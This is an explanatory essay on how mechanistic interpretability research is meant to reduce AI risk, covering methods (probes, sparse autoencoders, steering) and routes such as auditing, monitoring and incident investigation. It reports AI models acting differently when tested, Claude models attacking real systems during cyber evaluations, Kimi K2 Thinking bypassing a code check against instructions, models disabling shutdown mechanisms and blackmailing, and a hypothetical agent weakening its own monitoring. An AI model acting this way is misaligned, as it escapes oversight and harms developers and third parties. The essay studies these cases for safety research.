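# Theories of change for mechanistic interpretability: how researchers decide which problems are worth pursuing

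## What mechanistic interpretability is and what a theory of change must show

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks inside neural networks to explain what they do. Engineers choose a modern AI model's design, data and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and its makers mostly cannot say how it does so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap".

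Worry about the risks of advanced AI motivates much of the field's work. Testing a model's outputs shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone thought to try. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere, or behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Examining the models' internals might reveal the difference. Researchers disagree about how realistic this hope is and what kind of examination would help, and their views on these questions determine which problems they work on.

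### From text to activations

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer takes a stretch of text and predicts the next piece. Suppose the text is "red blue red blue red".

The model first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), here five of them, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last "red" compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mix of what it finds there. The other components, multi-layer perceptrons or MLPs, transform the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the vector it has read,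 so that after layer $\ell$ the vector at a given position is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLPs have contributed so far. (This leaves out a rescaling step.) After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final "red" into a score for every token it knows, and "blue" comes out on top.

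A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and they differ for every input. Its weights are the numbers fixed by training, and they determine what each component does with its input. Because the components' contributions add up, a researcher can delete one, or replace it with the value it had on a different text, and see whether the model still predicts "blue". This is a cleaner intervention than neuroscientists can make in a brain.

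### Circuits, features and the tools for finding them

Researchers know a good part of the answer for this example. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The circuit here is a pair of attention heads that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. One head records, at each position, which token came just before. At the final "red", the other head finds the earlier token that followed a "red", which is "blue", and raises the score of "blue". Even this textbook explanation is partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, point out that a full account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it.

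Features are the properties of the input, or of the model's own reasoning, that the network represents internally and that circuits compute with. For example, the vector at "blue" probably encodes that this is a colour word. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict a concept and causally affect behaviour connected with it. Researchers usually look for a direction in activation space and measure the feature's strength by how far the current vector extends in that direction.

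Why directions, when single neurons would be easier to read? Because many neurons are polysemantic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A toy model by Elhage and colleagues shows the effect. It squeezes five features $x$ into two numbers and tries to recover them:

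$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When all the features are usually present, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is absent 90% of the time, it fits in all five and tolerates some interference, since the features seldom collide. How well this picture describes large language models is still in dispute.

If features overlap, something has to pull them apart, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known attempt. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large learned set. Its encoder turns $h$ into a long list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from that list. Training minimises

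$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Training doesn't specify what each feature should represent, so a person, or more often now another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label.

A probe starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind. The researcher collects the model's activations on, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, then trains a small classifier to separate them. Success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

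Researchers use steering vectors to intervene on a model. They take a direction that represents a concept and add it to the activations while the model runs to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept. One way to find such a direction that takes little compute is to run the model on two prompts that differ in the concept and take the difference between their activations.

### What counts as mechanistic

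Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on circuits in vision models, to distinguish that work from methods that only highlight the important pixels of an image. Researchers began turning to language models in 2021. SAEs followed in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its goal. Nanda (2025) described the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move to work that researchers can check on today's models.

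The DeepMind post also gives a usable definition of mechanistic interpretability as work that meets two conditions. It is "mechanistic" because it concerns a model's internals (its weights and activations), and "interpretability" because it aims to understand or explain the model's behaviour. The two conditions form a two-by-two table, whose other three cells contain work that meets only the first condition, only the second, or neither.

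| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, e.g. tracing the circuit behind a prediction | "Model internals", e.g. steering a model, or running a probe as an alarm |
| Without them | Black-box interpretability, e.g. reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | Standard machine learning, e.g. training on better data |

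The team now works in all the cells except the last, and says that it does not much care what anyone calls the result.

Other researchers do care where the field's boundary lies, and probes show why it is hard to draw. Under DeepMind's definition, a probe counts as mechanistic interpretability when someone uses it to explain a model. Barez and colleagues also require the researcher to intervene on the direction the probe found and show an effect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) admits only falsifiable, causal explanations of the model itself, and its definition is meant to exclude research that starts from human concepts, as probing does. Bereska and Gavves reserve the name for attempts to specify a network's computation completely. An even stricter proposal, which Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss, would require the whole causal path from input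 to output and would exclude most of the field's own early work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so there is no agreed way to choose among these definitions.

The use of the term "mechanistic" is partly a product of social history. Language researchers were already probing networks and studying single neurons by about 2016. The newcomers, many of them from AI safety, published largely on blogs and forums, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the older group's complaint that the newcomers overlooked established work. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" often identifies who did the research and has little to do with how they did it.

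How the terms are defined affects how we judge the field's track record. Interpretability already has applications if steering and alarm probes count, but very few if only complete causal explanations do.

### Theories of change

A theory of change sets out the steps by which a piece of research is meant to lead to an outcome. For interpretability, there are four: a research result, a tool built on it, a decision that someone makes differently because of the tool, and less risk from AI. Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability studies assume that understanding leads to safer systems, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption. Writing out the steps helps researchers see which ones could fail.

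The decision is the easiest part of a theory of change to leave out. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, gives a one-sentence theory of change for pragmatic interpretability (work that targets safety problems directly and accepts partial understanding): researchers apply their skills to concrete problems to produce monitoring and control tools with measurable effects on real safety issues. This covers the result, the tool and the hoped-for benefit, but not who would act on the tool's output or what they would do.

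An example in the DeepMind post has all four parts. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (actions against its developers' intentions) and found that the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them for that reason. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition (the result) and subtracted it while the tests ran (the tool). The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Anyone deciding whether to release the model could no longer rely on the 0% rate, and a developer that knows about a fault can fix it or guard against it.

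The four steps fit together, but some are less certain than others. The DeepMind team notes that the vector might contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team thinks this is unlikely here. It also calls current alignment tests highly contrived, so the step from 8% on such tests to preventing real-world harm is the least certain.

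A further gap is that the models that worry people most do not exist yet. The team therefore names an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. In the Sonnet case, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress one test-aware behaviour in a current model. The chain then also depends on how closely the proxy task resembles the future problem.

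### Five demands

Different chains require very different things of the research at their start. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about how much of a network researchers need to understand. Watching for one kind of behaviour may require understanding a small part of the network on a narrow range of inputs, whereas a mathematical guarantee may require understanding everything the network does. The extent of understanding is one of five demands that matter when researchers choose problems.

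Completeness is how much of the network, and how many of its possible inputs, the understanding has to cover. Claims that something is absent require the most coverage. For example, to show that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users, researchers would have to check the whole network across all possible inputs.

Precision is how exact and reliable each finding has to be. An explanation can be right on average and still be useless for a particular case. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which circuits approximated a model's average performance on a task well but its behaviour on individual examples poorly.

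Third, a theory of change must show that its methods will keep working as the model changes. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe fires, training may avoid the penalty by storing the concept in another direction, so that the probe stops firing but the behaviour continues. Ordinary updates pose a milder version of this problem, since a finding about last month's weights may not hold for this month's.

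Using a method takes researchers' time as well as computing power, and it can slow experiments. The last requirement is that the method work before the decision it is supposed to inform. Even a perfect audit can't inform the decision to release a model if it is finished after the release.

A probe that monitors every request to a deployed model for signs of misuse runs constantly, so the compute it uses matters most. On a model with 8 billion weights and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion that the model already performs. The probe needs almost no completeness, since one usable direction is enough, and developers can build it today. But its precision may be too low. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 harmful requests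 and 9,999 harmless ones out of every million. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, which is tolerable if a slower, more careful check follows but not if each alarm blocks a customer.

A proof of safety reverses nearly all of these requirements. It would establish mathematically that a model's behaviour satisfies some property on every input of a given kind. One overlooked component could invalidate the proof, so it must account for nearly everything in the model, and every step must be exact. Compute matters less, because developers would need the proof only once per version of the model, not once per token, although any retraining would require a new proof. The approach is weakest on readiness. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the accuracy of a single-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, and even this took great effort. Sharkey and colleagues judged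 in January 2025 that proofs of any interesting property of a large general system were well beyond what the field could do, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still saw a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety.

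## Routes from understanding a model to reducing risk

In 2019 Chris Olah led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's interpretation of his long discussions with Olah. It lists four ways interpretability could help with safety, in Olah's order of importance.

The first route was auditing, in which developers would check what a model had learned before releasing it. If they found something dangerous, they would throw the model away and train another. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger added that auditing helps as long as the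 model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

The second route was deliberate design, in which engineers improve models by understanding why they work instead of by trial and error. Olah expected this would also help people notice when a model has not been analysed. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they notice when nobody has done so.

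Olah's third way was to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The danger is that the model learns to look right to whoever inspects it. The fourth was "microscope AI", in which people train a model only to predict, study what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. For example, they might study a translation system to learn what it knows about language instead of using it to translate. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents and was relying mostly on the other three ways.

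All this assumed that advanced models would be understandable. Olah guessed that models' concepts would get clearer as the models improved to about human level, and would become alien beyond that.

Three years later Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), several of them from Hubinger's post. A small discussion group scored each argument out of ten. Help for alignment research ranked first, auditing for deception second and full auditing third, while regulation ranked second to last and coordination between developers last. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and asked readers not to take them seriously. Full auditing was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments, and the group also disagreed about using interpretability tools during training. A long critique in 2023 rejected almost all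 of the list. Nanda, who had written the list in one to three hours, mostly sided with the critique's opponents and still thought it better to keep several theories in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory.

Most of the 19 theories of change fit into six routes: debugging, auditing before release, monitoring during use, shaping training, science that predicts future systems, and evidence for regulators and rival developers. Microscope AI falls outside these routes because it is a different way of using AI.

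One hypothetical incident shows how the routes differ. Suppose a company asks its AI coding agent to speed up the program that logs what the company's agents do and flags dangerous commands. The agent's patch makes the program faster but contains a security flaw that lets some commands run without being logged. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses a flaw of this kind as an example.

### Debugging

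In debugging, researchers trace a fault to its cause after something has gone wrong. Engineers then choose a fix aimed at that cause, which removes the fault from the next version of the model. The 2022 group gave its top ranking to an argument of this kind, that researchers learn more from each experiment if they can see why a model gives misaligned answers.

An engineer might suspect that the instruction to make the program faster caused the flawed patch. The engineer could reword the instruction, rerun the agent a hundred times and count the flaws. If the flaws disappear, a sentence telling the agent to keep every check may be enough to fix the problem.

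Addressing one cause often won't be enough to fix a behaviour, because causes combine. *Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations that Nanda co-advised, includes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a funding email for a surveillance company. In 65% of runs, it added warnings to the email about what it had learned of the company's main client. Removing the ethically troubling material cut this to 35%, so addressing that cause alone would have fixed only about half of the behaviour. The rate fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several concerns at once.

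The weakest step is therefore the one from explaining a fault to repairing it. Debugging requires a precise explanation of the particular fault, and methods that are available now and fast enough for an engineer who is waiting. The explanation can be far from complete, because nobody has to understand the parts of the model that worked.

### Auditing before release

An audit looks for faults that nobody has reported yet. Researchers learn how models represent something such as an intention to deceive, and auditors search a finished model for that representation. If they find it, the developer retrains the model or holds it back, so the faulty version never reaches users. For the coding agent, auditors would have to examine the model before the company gave it access to the monitoring program. They would need to determine whether the model tends to weaken oversight, without a flawed patch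 to start from.

Nanda distinguished two kinds of audit. A full audit is meant to give developers enough confidence to release the model. An audit for deception only has to find one kind of fault, and Nanda thought that inspecting random parts of the model might be enough, so it is a fallback if interpretability proves harder than hoped.

Both versions are weakest on what a developer may conclude when the auditors find nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It had never tried a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

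Auditing requires a more complete understanding of the model than the other routes do, at least when the aim is to clear a model for release. The tools also have to be ready by the release date and work on models that recognise when they are being tested. Cost matters less, because each version is audited only once.

### Monitoring in use

None of Nanda's 19 arguments clearly covers monitoring a deployed model, although probes now make this one of the easiest routes to start on. Researchers find an activation signal that accompanies sabotage, and engineers build a monitor that checks for it continuously. When the monitor detects the signal, an operator or another program blocks the action. In our example, the monitor would flag the agent while it was writing the patch, and the company would hold the patch for review.

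DeepMind's team imagines monitoring models in stages. Probes would run first, since they reuse computation the model has already done. AI investigators would then examine whatever the probes flag, which takes more resources than running a probe but fewer than a human investigation.

The weakest step is generalizing from the probe's training examples to real cases. Developers have plenty of harmful requests to train on but very little genuine sabotage, so they have to stage it, and the signal in staged sabotage may be missing from the real kind. The probe also has to meet the requirements already described, mainly low compute use and high precision, and engineers have to recheck it whenever the model changes.

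There is a case for monitoring that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read its models' written reasoning and found that they would have missed the worst of the four incidents. The model had written that the targets were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. A probe might also have failed, but probably for a different reason.

### Shaping training

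Developers can use what they know about a model's internals to change what it learns. Olah's feedback on process is one form of this. DeepMind's team points to two newer ones, both for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples). The first deletes the directions that represent an unwanted concept while the model trains, so the model must learn a solution that doesn't use them. The second, preventative steering, adds the unwanted concept during training and stops adding it afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

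Suppose the coding agent had learned to drop checks because its training rewarded fast code. A developer could look for a direction that represents dropping checks and delete it during that part of the training. If this worked, the agent would learn to write fast code that still logged everything.

But a model may learn to get round the intervention during training. DeepMind's team accepts that all such methods fail under enough optimisation pressure, and hopes only to nudge a model towards a different solution that is about as easy to learn. Researchers disagree about whether even this is wise. A developer would also have to rework its training systems for a method that may work no better than improving the data.

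The hardest requirement for this route is that the method keep working as the model changes, which happens at every training step. The next hardest is keeping the method's compute use low, because it has to run throughout training. The developer needs to know that the direction represents the right concept, but doesn't need to understand the whole network.

### Science that predicts future systems

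Basic science might also help developers prepare for dangers in models they have not built yet. Researchers would find regularities in how mechanisms develop, and forecasters would extend them to larger models. Nanda's example is the pair of attention heads that continues "red blue red" with "blue". These heads appear abruptly during training, which suggests that models can gain other abilities abruptly too.

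A researcher on this route treats the flawed patch as one data point and asks whether larger agents trained in the same way plant more flaws, and whether the tendency grows steadily or appears all at once. If it appears all at once, a developer can't rely on seeing mild cases first, and should strengthen its monitoring before training the next agent.

The scientific route is weakest when it extrapolates from current models to future ones. A regularity that holds in every model today may fail in the ones that matter, for example if Olah's guess about alien concepts is right. This route therefore needs findings that hold across models and are precise enough to produce forecasts that could be proven wrong. The research can be slow, and the cost of any single experiment matters little, but the findings have to arrive before the systems they describe.

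Better understanding may also help developers build more capable models sooner. Olah thought any such speedup would come from deliberate design working better than trial and error, and he expected the gain in safety to outweigh the risk from faster development.

### Evidence for regulators and rival developers

The sixth route depends on people outside the company. Researchers could develop a test that regulators trust and require developers to pass. Rival developers might each be willing to hold back if they could check that the others were doing the same, and interpretability would let them examine one another's systems. Nanda also listed softer effects, such as making interpretation a precaution that everyone expects before a release. A well-documented case of a deceptive model could also convince sceptics or help developers agree to slow down, he suggested. Sharkey and colleagues add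 that interpretability could help verify international treaties, but warn that lobbyists can misuse the research.

Suppose the company tells a regulator that the flaw in its monitoring program was an honest mistake by the agent. The company owns the weights and logs and decides which to release, so the regulator has good reason to want more than the company's word. A rival deciding whether to pause has even better reason. Convincing outsiders is the weakest step, because they have to be able to repeat the investigation or at least send in someone they trust.

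Anthropic's incidents were a partial test of this. In July 2026 the company said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. A reader commenting on *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* doubted this and asked whether Anthropic had examined the model's activations or only its written reasoning. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims from the reasoning alone. By then it had published the transcript of the worst incident and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator. METR gets wide access to transcripts and may interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first phase lasts eight weeks.

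Evidence also has to change what somebody does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), which argues for investigating such incidents, says that developers have many options short of withdrawing a model. This is its reply to the common objection that they won't withdraw a profitable model whatever an investigation finds. A company can accept a less useful model in exchange for tighter monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. It might do so out of self-interest, since a model that sabotages research slows the company down. The self-interest argument seems right for companies that fear sabotage, but it is less reassuring when the danger is to people outside the company.

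The evidence this route requires depends on the claim. One precise and well-supported case may be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but inspectors would also need completeness to certify that a model complies with a rule about all its behaviour. In either case, the work has to be ready before a law or an agreement relies on it. The evidence must also come from someone other than the developer or be open to checking, which the other routes mostly don't require.

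The low scores for regulation and coordination in 2022 may be misleading. The same group gave fourth place to evidence for and against particular theories of how AI could go wrong, and regulators or rivals would need that kind of evidence before acting.

A researcher's choice of route goes a long way towards settling which questions are worth the time:

| Route | Two questions it favours | A question it makes unimportant |
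|---|---|---|
| Debugging | What in the input or the activations caused this fault? What did the last round of training change inside the model? | Do the known features cover everything the model represents? |
| Auditing before release | Can auditors find a flaw that a colleague planted? Does the model act differently when it recognises a test? | How cheaply can a method run on every token? |
| Monitoring in use | Does a probe trained on staged sabotage catch real sabotage? How can probes raise fewer false alarms on long texts? | By what steps does the model compute the property that the probe detects? |
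| Shaping training | Can developers change what a model learns from the same data? Does a probe still work after a model has trained against it? | What caused one incident in a model that nobody will train again? |
| Predictive science | Which circuits recur in models of different sizes? Which abilities appear suddenly? | Which tool finds the most faults in this month's model? |
| Evidence for outsiders | Can an outsider repeat the developer's investigation? What would convince a sceptic? | How can a developer make its private alarm slightly more accurate? |

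### DeepMind's list and the single incident

DeepMind's team published a list of four theories of change in December 2025. The first is to work out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. The second is to strengthen other safety work, for example by subtracting test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5, or by comparing a model before and after a safety technique to see what the technique actually did.

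Third, the team wants to prevent severe misbehaviour by models that may already be misaligned. This is the aim of AI control, a research programme on getting useful work out of models that nobody fully trusts. The team thinks interpretability can help here only in limited ways, mainly through monitors that need little compute, investigations of whatever those monitors flag, and ways to detect a model that is deliberately underperforming. Control researchers can test most safeguards by measuring how well a model subverts them, but they have more difficulty measuring how much an interpretability tool adds to a complicated set of safeguards. The fourth theory of change is to help align models directly by shaping training.

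The team left full auditing off the list because it considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but poor at being complete or precise. The team therefore chose theories of change that don't require high-confidence explanations.

This is also why the team looks for evidence against a model in a single incident rather than trying to prove models safe. A proof that a model will never sabotage the code that monitors it would have to cover every possible input. To test the claim that an agent knew it was opening a hole in the monitoring program on one occasion, investigators can gather evidence for and against it and stop when they have enough. The team calls this "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". The team admits that the approach doesn't address the harder problem of what to do about a model that seems aligned and has never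 visibly misbehaved.

The verdict affects which safeguards the company needs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls a harmful act a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. If the coding agent made a mistake, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. An agent that meant to open the hole would get round the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

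Bad behaviour alone doesn't show that a model is scheming. The same work lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found more benign explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. In another, deleting a single instruction about pursuing goals cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people from 86% to 18%. Because the post was meant to show that innocent causes are common, its examples can't be used to estimate how often such causes lie behind alarming behaviour. They do justify investigating before claiming that a model is scheming.

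*Model Incrimination* (2026) tests a two-step procedure for such investigations. The investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about its motives, then test them by editing the environment and rerunning the model. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking was asked to add an automatic check that blocks faulty code, but the existing code was full of errors, so the check blocked the model's own work. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did this less often when the investigators left fewer errors in the code. When asked what someone else should do in that situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone. The investigators concluded that it was avoiding effort.

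To test whether Kimi knew that the user would object to its cheating, investigators let it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model with something to hide should pick the narrow option more often after cheating, and Kimi never did. But it may have recognised the test or misunderstood it. Clearing a model, even within one incident, is hard for the same reason that proving safety is hard. The investigator has to argue from the absence of a behaviour.

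For the flawed patch, the most informative experiment would vary whose actions the program monitors. If the agent leaves the hole only when the program monitors the agent itself, confusion about speed is a poor explanation. The company can run this experiment only if it kept the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time.

This procedure does not require access to activations. *Why did my model do that?* did not use them, and *Model Incrimination* reports that reading the reasoning and editing the environment were highly effective. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. This result is discouraging for anyone who expects the tools to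 reveal causes, although most of the behaviours were simple ones, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may help more with elaborate deception.

Anthropic's September assessment is the fullest attempt so far to reach such a verdict on real harm. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real at only 1% of its actions.

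The investigators then edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the upload. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time either way. It gave up its original route to the upload only when the transcript included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.

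A tool that translates activations into text gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's output described it as real in 44. Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive because the tool can produce fabricated content.

It concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but had hidden nothing and pursued no goal beyond its task. DeepMind's question allows two answers, scheming or confusion, and the best-studied real case fits neither well. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) has the same difficulty with a larger set of incidents, collected from public sources. The line between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is blurred, and its classifier defaults to ordinary error when the case is unclear.

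That default is sensible for today's models, which make many ordinary errors, but it may become less sensible. One commenter on *Why did my model do that?* expects reasoning models to get away with seeming confused more often, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a competent misaligned model will act where it has an innocent explanation available. A security flaw in a patch meant to save time is an example.

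## The case for reverse-engineering whole networks

If a capable model with bad intentions acts only where it has an innocent explanation, its behaviour may never show whether it was scheming or confused. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives this as one reason to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks. Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) presents a personal view, not OpenAI's, and came out in the same month that Google DeepMind's team gave up the aim of complete understanding.

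### Debuggers and unfamiliar models

Gao thinks that studying a model through its behaviour is like looking for a bug with print statements, lines that display one value each time a program runs. Each run gives a small clue, and the programmer may build up a wrong picture from them. A debugger pauses the program and displays all its variables, and the programmer often discovers several mistaken assumptions at once.

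Investigators can rerun the coding agent with reworded instructions to try to infer why it dropped the logging check. With a debugger for the network, they could look up which computation led the agent to drop the check and whether the agent had represented what the check was for. Nobody has such a debugger yet. Karvonen and colleagues' discouraging result is evidence against today's tools, but it doesn't test what a far more complete understanding would allow.

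Gao's other argument is that future models will probably look very different from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes to the model would break it. Without that knowledge, the method can stop working without warning, as can happen when someone fixes a program by switching settings until it works. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

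### Earlier versions of the goal

The ambition is older than Gao's essay. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, defended starting from the smallest parts of a network because researchers who start from their own hypotheses are easily fooled. For example, a probe on the middle layer of an image model may detect dogs' heads accurately even if the layer has no dog-head detector, only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes that together predict a dog's head. Olah wanted circuits to serve as a foundation, as machine code does for software. Programmers rarely work in machine code, but they can check any claim about a program against it.

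Olah hoped to support safety claims such as "a model will never lie", which have to hold even on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers might be able to go through a complete set of features one by one, which they can't do with every possible input. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

Two kinds of regularity might keep the work manageable. Features often come in families, such as neurons for a particular word in a particular language, so one pattern can describe many features. Circuits may also recur across models, which would save researchers from starting over with each new model.

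In 2024, Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the hope of reverse-engineering whole networks into a research plan. Researchers would break a network into parts, describe what each part does, and check that the descriptions predict what happens when someone alters a part. Sharkey measured progress by how short a description can get without losing accuracy, because a printout of all the weights is accurate but explains nothing. The plan relied on SAEs to find the parts. Eventually, developers would release a "decompiled" copy of each large model that computes directly with readable features. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Sharkey wrote that the wave of research that includes SAEs had entered a crisis. Sharkey now works on decomposing weights instead.

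### Measuring understanding

Gao admits that nobody has a fully rigorous definition of "full understanding", but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it anyway. One way is to test explanations of features. Given only an explanation, such as "active inside quoted text", someone predicts how active the feature will be at every token of a new text. Researchers then replace the real activations with the predicted ones, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it performs. If the feature's activation also depends on how deeply the quotation is nested, the predictions will be inaccurate and performance will drop.

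The other measure tests circuits. A circuit is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task when researchers delete everything else, and necessary if the model fails when they delete only the circuit. The results depend heavily on the method of deletion. Researchers often use mean ablation, which freezes a component at its average value. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is stricter. If an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, researchers must be able to give it the value it had on any other text without harming performance. If the explanation treats two values as equivalent, swapping them must not harm performance either.

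Gao writes that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests available. Gao takes this as evidence that the field has plenty of room to improve before it runs out of tests, and suggests passing a weak test first, then a stricter one. Research on AI capabilities has advanced quickly in much the same way, without an agreed definition of general intelligence. Gao worries more about a social obstacle. A familiar-looking circuit that passes a harder test makes an unexciting paper, so the field has to reward rigour for its own sake.

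When every method scores zero on a hard test, researchers can't use the test to rank the methods, although the zeros don't show that the goal is impossible. Useful feedback therefore comes from weaker tests, and it matters how easily a bad method can score well on them.

### Networks built to be readable

The main evidence in Gao's essay comes from a project at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron in an ordinary (dense) model connects to thousands of others. Limiting each neuron to a few connections makes it harder for the model to spread one concept across many neurons.

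The researchers trained models with much the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero.

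They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node $i$ (a neuron or a single channel into or out of a layer) a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0. A node that is switched off keeps its average value $\bar{x}_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

An optimiser searched for switches that minimise

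$$L_{\text{task}} + k\sum_i m_i$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's error on the task and $k$ sets the penalty for each extra node. The target was an error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% each time. At any given error, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

The simplest circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron near the start of the model responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it still works when the researchers mean-ablate the rest of the model.

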